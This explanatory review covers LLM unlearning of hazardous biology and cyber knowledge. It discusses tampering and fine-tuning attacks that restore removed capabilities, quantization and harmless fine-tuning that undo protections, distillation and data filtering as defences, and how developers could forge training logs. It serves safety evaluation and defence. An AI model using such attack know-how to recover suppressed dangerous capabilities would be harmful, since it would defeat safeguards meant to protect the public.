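A fine-tuning test is useful even if a company keeps its weights private and its users can't fine-tune the model, because the test usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could extract. Che and colleagues checked whether tampering predicts the success of prompt attacks that a tester hasn't tried. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

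Other kinds of tampering better predicted which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks, with the success of activation attacks, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all correlating with the success of prompt attacks. With four attacks as predictors, using both tampering and prompt results instead of prompt results alone raised the correlation for predictions of the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation between attacks, so a tester can probably learn most of what matters from a few different types of attack.

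All 65 models were derived from the same original model, and most were successive versions from the same unlearning runs, so they are not 65 independent cases. The evidence that testing with prompts alone underestimates what remains in the weights is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact correlations.

### Recent evidence for and against durable unlearning

Researchers have proposed an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ordinary NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of the loss. The model performs badly on the forget set at exactly those weights, but a small move in the right direction restores its performance. More robust methods train against the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

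minimise over θ the maximum over small δ of L(θ + δ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L is the unlearning loss. The capability then has to stay absent for all weights in a neighbourhood of θ.

Some new methods are reportedly more durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes MCU, a method that draws on the minor components of a model's internal representations. After relearning, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was markedly lower with MCU, and the method did not sacrifice general usefulness. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that how far unlearning moves a model is a poor guide to its resistance to attack, and proposes a measure based on how the forget and retain data align. This measure could help developers identify weak methods before running resource-intensive attacks.

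There is broader evidence that unlearning can hide a capability without removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a test in which researchers changed an unlearned model's activations but not its weights. The model's biology score returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap also found that most methods hid cybersecurity knowledge.

The problem may be worse in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much further training each model needed to match an ordinary model on medical text. That amount, as a share of the original training, fell with model size for every approach, but it fell fastest for RMU. Extending the trend to frontier models is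 speculative because they are far larger, but a developer shouldn't assume that a result from a small model carries over to a larger one.

Later tests can also overturn positive results. RepNoise was designed to resist fine-tuning, yet Deeb and Roger recovered the lost knowledge after trying more training settings, and Che and colleagues raised its score from 29% to 65%. A durability claim is more useful if it includes how much training the model withstood, on what kind of data, and how hard the testers searched for better settings. For example, a regulator can check the claim "resisted 500 steps in 20 configurations" but not "permanently removed".

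### How ordinary changes can undo unlearning

Unlearned knowledge can return without an attack. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others showing that unlearning can fail when a developer stores the weights at lower precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. Rounding offers a simple explanation. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place, and the change disappears. A retain term encourages small changes, so it may make unlearning more vulnerable to rounding.

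Harmless fine-tuning can have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, and the protection rapidly became ineffective. A hospital or bank that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could restore the hazardous knowledge without knowing the model had ever had it.

Given these results, a developer should run the hazardous-knowledge test on an unlearned model at every precision it releases, because the 4-bit version may fail a test that the 16-bit version passes. This applies even though developers would normally expect lower precision to change a model's behaviour very little. The developer should also repeat the test after every fine-tuning run, merge, pruning or batch of weight edits, whatever the purpose of the change.

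A relearning test takes more resources, so it makes sense to run it on the first version claimed to have lost the capability, and again after any change to many of the weights. Developers who publish weights can't test every copy that others make, but before release they can fine-tune the model on harmless text and report how much of the knowledge returns. *TamperBench* (2026) provides shared software that applies both harmless and hostile fine-tuning to a model, then measures its safety and general ability. This makes results from different developers easier to compare.

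### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

If the knowledge survives in the old weights, one solution is to discard those weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment that also shows why the equivalence claim is difficult to test. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

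This would be nearly perfect unlearning of Korean by the usual technical definition. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division. Matching a clean model's outputs therefore doesn't show that unlearning will survive fine-tuning.

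Developers rarely have a clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead. Their method, called UNDO, first applies ordinary unlearning, then damages a copy of the resulting model, and finally trains the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs. The damage follows a formula:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. With α and β both at 1, the copy starts from random weights.

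Discarding more of the old model made the knowledge harder to recover but required more training to repair the copy. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much compute. Developers also had to label only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it. In the language and arithmetic experiments, UNDO kept its advantage under long attacks that weakened the protection from RepNoise and from a method based on avoiding sharp minima.

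The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, its WMDP scores rose more slowly under relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the original model had seen. That is plausible, but nobody has shown with a large model that more training would close the gap.

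UNDO is plainly training, because it uses gradient descent on a large amount of text to rebuild most of a model. A company that ran its strongest version on someone else's model would probably exceed the EU's one-third compute threshold, unlike one that ran RMU.

### Filtering the data before pre-training

A developer can also prevent the model from learning the material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents passed a check against a keyword list, which took almost no compute. In the two-stage filter, a small classifier then examined the documents containing at least two listed terms. The stricter filter removed all of those documents, about 8–9% of the data, without using the classifier.

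The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated benchmarks. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed topics, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

Even so, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the tokens used in the original training, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They suggest finding good data may be the real obstacle, since even the fairly harmless WMDP data were expensive to produce. It is unknown how much the need for good data would slow a capable attacker.

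Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination worked once the models were fine-tuned and then given the answer with the question. A company that adds web search to a filtered model therefore needs to test the whole product again, even though the weights are the same.

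Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for propensities. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. They speculate that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise without such documents.

The benefit of filtering depends heavily on how accurately a developer can label the data. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page about farming could lose its sentence on vaccines and keep the rest. Their largest model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model as they needed for a model treated with RMU. When whole documents were filtered, the attacker needed only 1.5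 times as many tokens as for RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering over circuit breaking. The two studies used different topics, filters and measures, so the size of the benefit from document filtering is still uncertain.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to handle labelling mistakes by controlling where a model stores what it learns. During pre-training, text labelled as biology could update only a reserved set of weights. Unlabelled biology text tended to update the same weights, so the method tolerated some labelling errors. After training, they set those weights to zero. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU.

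| Approach | Largest model tested | Cost | Measured resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation after unlearning | 2 billion parameters | 60–80% of a full retraining at the strongest setting | Equal to retraining in 100-million-parameter models, less clear on WMDP |
| Document filtering | 6.9 billion | Under 1% of training compute | Substantial through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens |
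| Token filtering | 1.8 billion | A small fraction of pre-training compute | 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Reserved weights | 254 million | About 6% more compute | 7 times as many tokens as RMU |

Filtering adds little compute only if the developer does it before the first training run. Applying it to an existing model requires a new pre-training run, which is clearly training. The reserved-weights method ends by setting some weights to zero, which is a weight edit without any gradients. This edit removes biology knowledge only because earlier training confined that knowledge to those weights, so a log entry for the edit alone would omit the training it depends on.

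### Why the final weights cannot prove unlearning

The equivalence claim requires establishing which data produced the model. Relearning tests can't do this because they measure only what the model can still do. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that no inspection of the final weights can do it either, because different datasets can produce the same model.

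Suppose a model has one parameter, and training sets it to the average of the data. Training on 2, 4 and 6 sets the parameter to 4, and so does training on 2 and 6. Someone who sees only the parameter can't tell whether the training data included the number 4. A developer asked to unlearn that number could change nothing and truthfully say that the model is identical to one retrained without it.

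A similar problem arises for large models, which learn from batches of examples. A dishonest developer could search for batches that omit the disputed data but produce almost the same updates, then use them to build a false training log. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that the most a developer can claim in an audit is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

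For dangerous capabilities, a developer can reply that what remains in the weights matters more than the history of the data. A regulator worried about bioweapons wants to know whether someone can recover the knowledge, and relearning tests provide evidence about that without settling where it came from. This reply is persuasive for the durability claim. It doesn't help with deletion requests, because a person is entitled to have their data removed whether or not the model can do anything dangerous.

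Deeb and Roger's definition of removal lies between the two positions. Under their definition, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 if the final weights would not be predictably different had the true year been 1949. This depends on what the procedure would do with different data, so a single weights file can't prove removal, but a relearning test can provide evidence against it.

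Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider produce evidence of deletion by comparing the original and unlearned models. For each answer, they compute

G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

If the original model gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned one 0.005, G is log 100, or about 4.6. The provider then checks how reliably G separates the data a user asked it to delete from the data it kept. Eight of the eleven unlearning methods passed this test in the main comparison, which used a benchmark of invented facts.

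For methods that fail, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage that increases G directly, until the deleted answers are typically about 400 times less likely per token. This makes the measure much less convincing as proof, because it shows that the provider changed the model's response to the right data, which a provider can do without removing the information. Their full system also keeps the original model running to draft answers and rejects drafts for which G is too high, so weights that still contain the user's data stay on the server. An auditor would have to ask which models the provider kept as well as what score it achieved.

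Utsunomiya and colleagues, whose copyright argument also depends on procedure, call for checks that can be verified before training starts, when there is still time to leave the data out.

A record is more credible if the developer couldn't have invented it afterwards. During the run, the developer could give an auditor checksums of the data and intermediate weights, before the auditor chooses which parts to repeat. If the developer later substituted batches that produce almost the same update, the resulting weights would have to match those it had already committed to. This makes forgery harder, but some forgery remains possible because an auditor repeating a gradient run has to accept some differences in the results.

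Even a flawless record of an RMU run would prove only that the developer ran RMU. In tests by Che and colleagues, a model treated with RMU could regain much of its hazardous knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning. A developer who claims to have removed a capability therefore has to supply the results of a relearning test along with the record.
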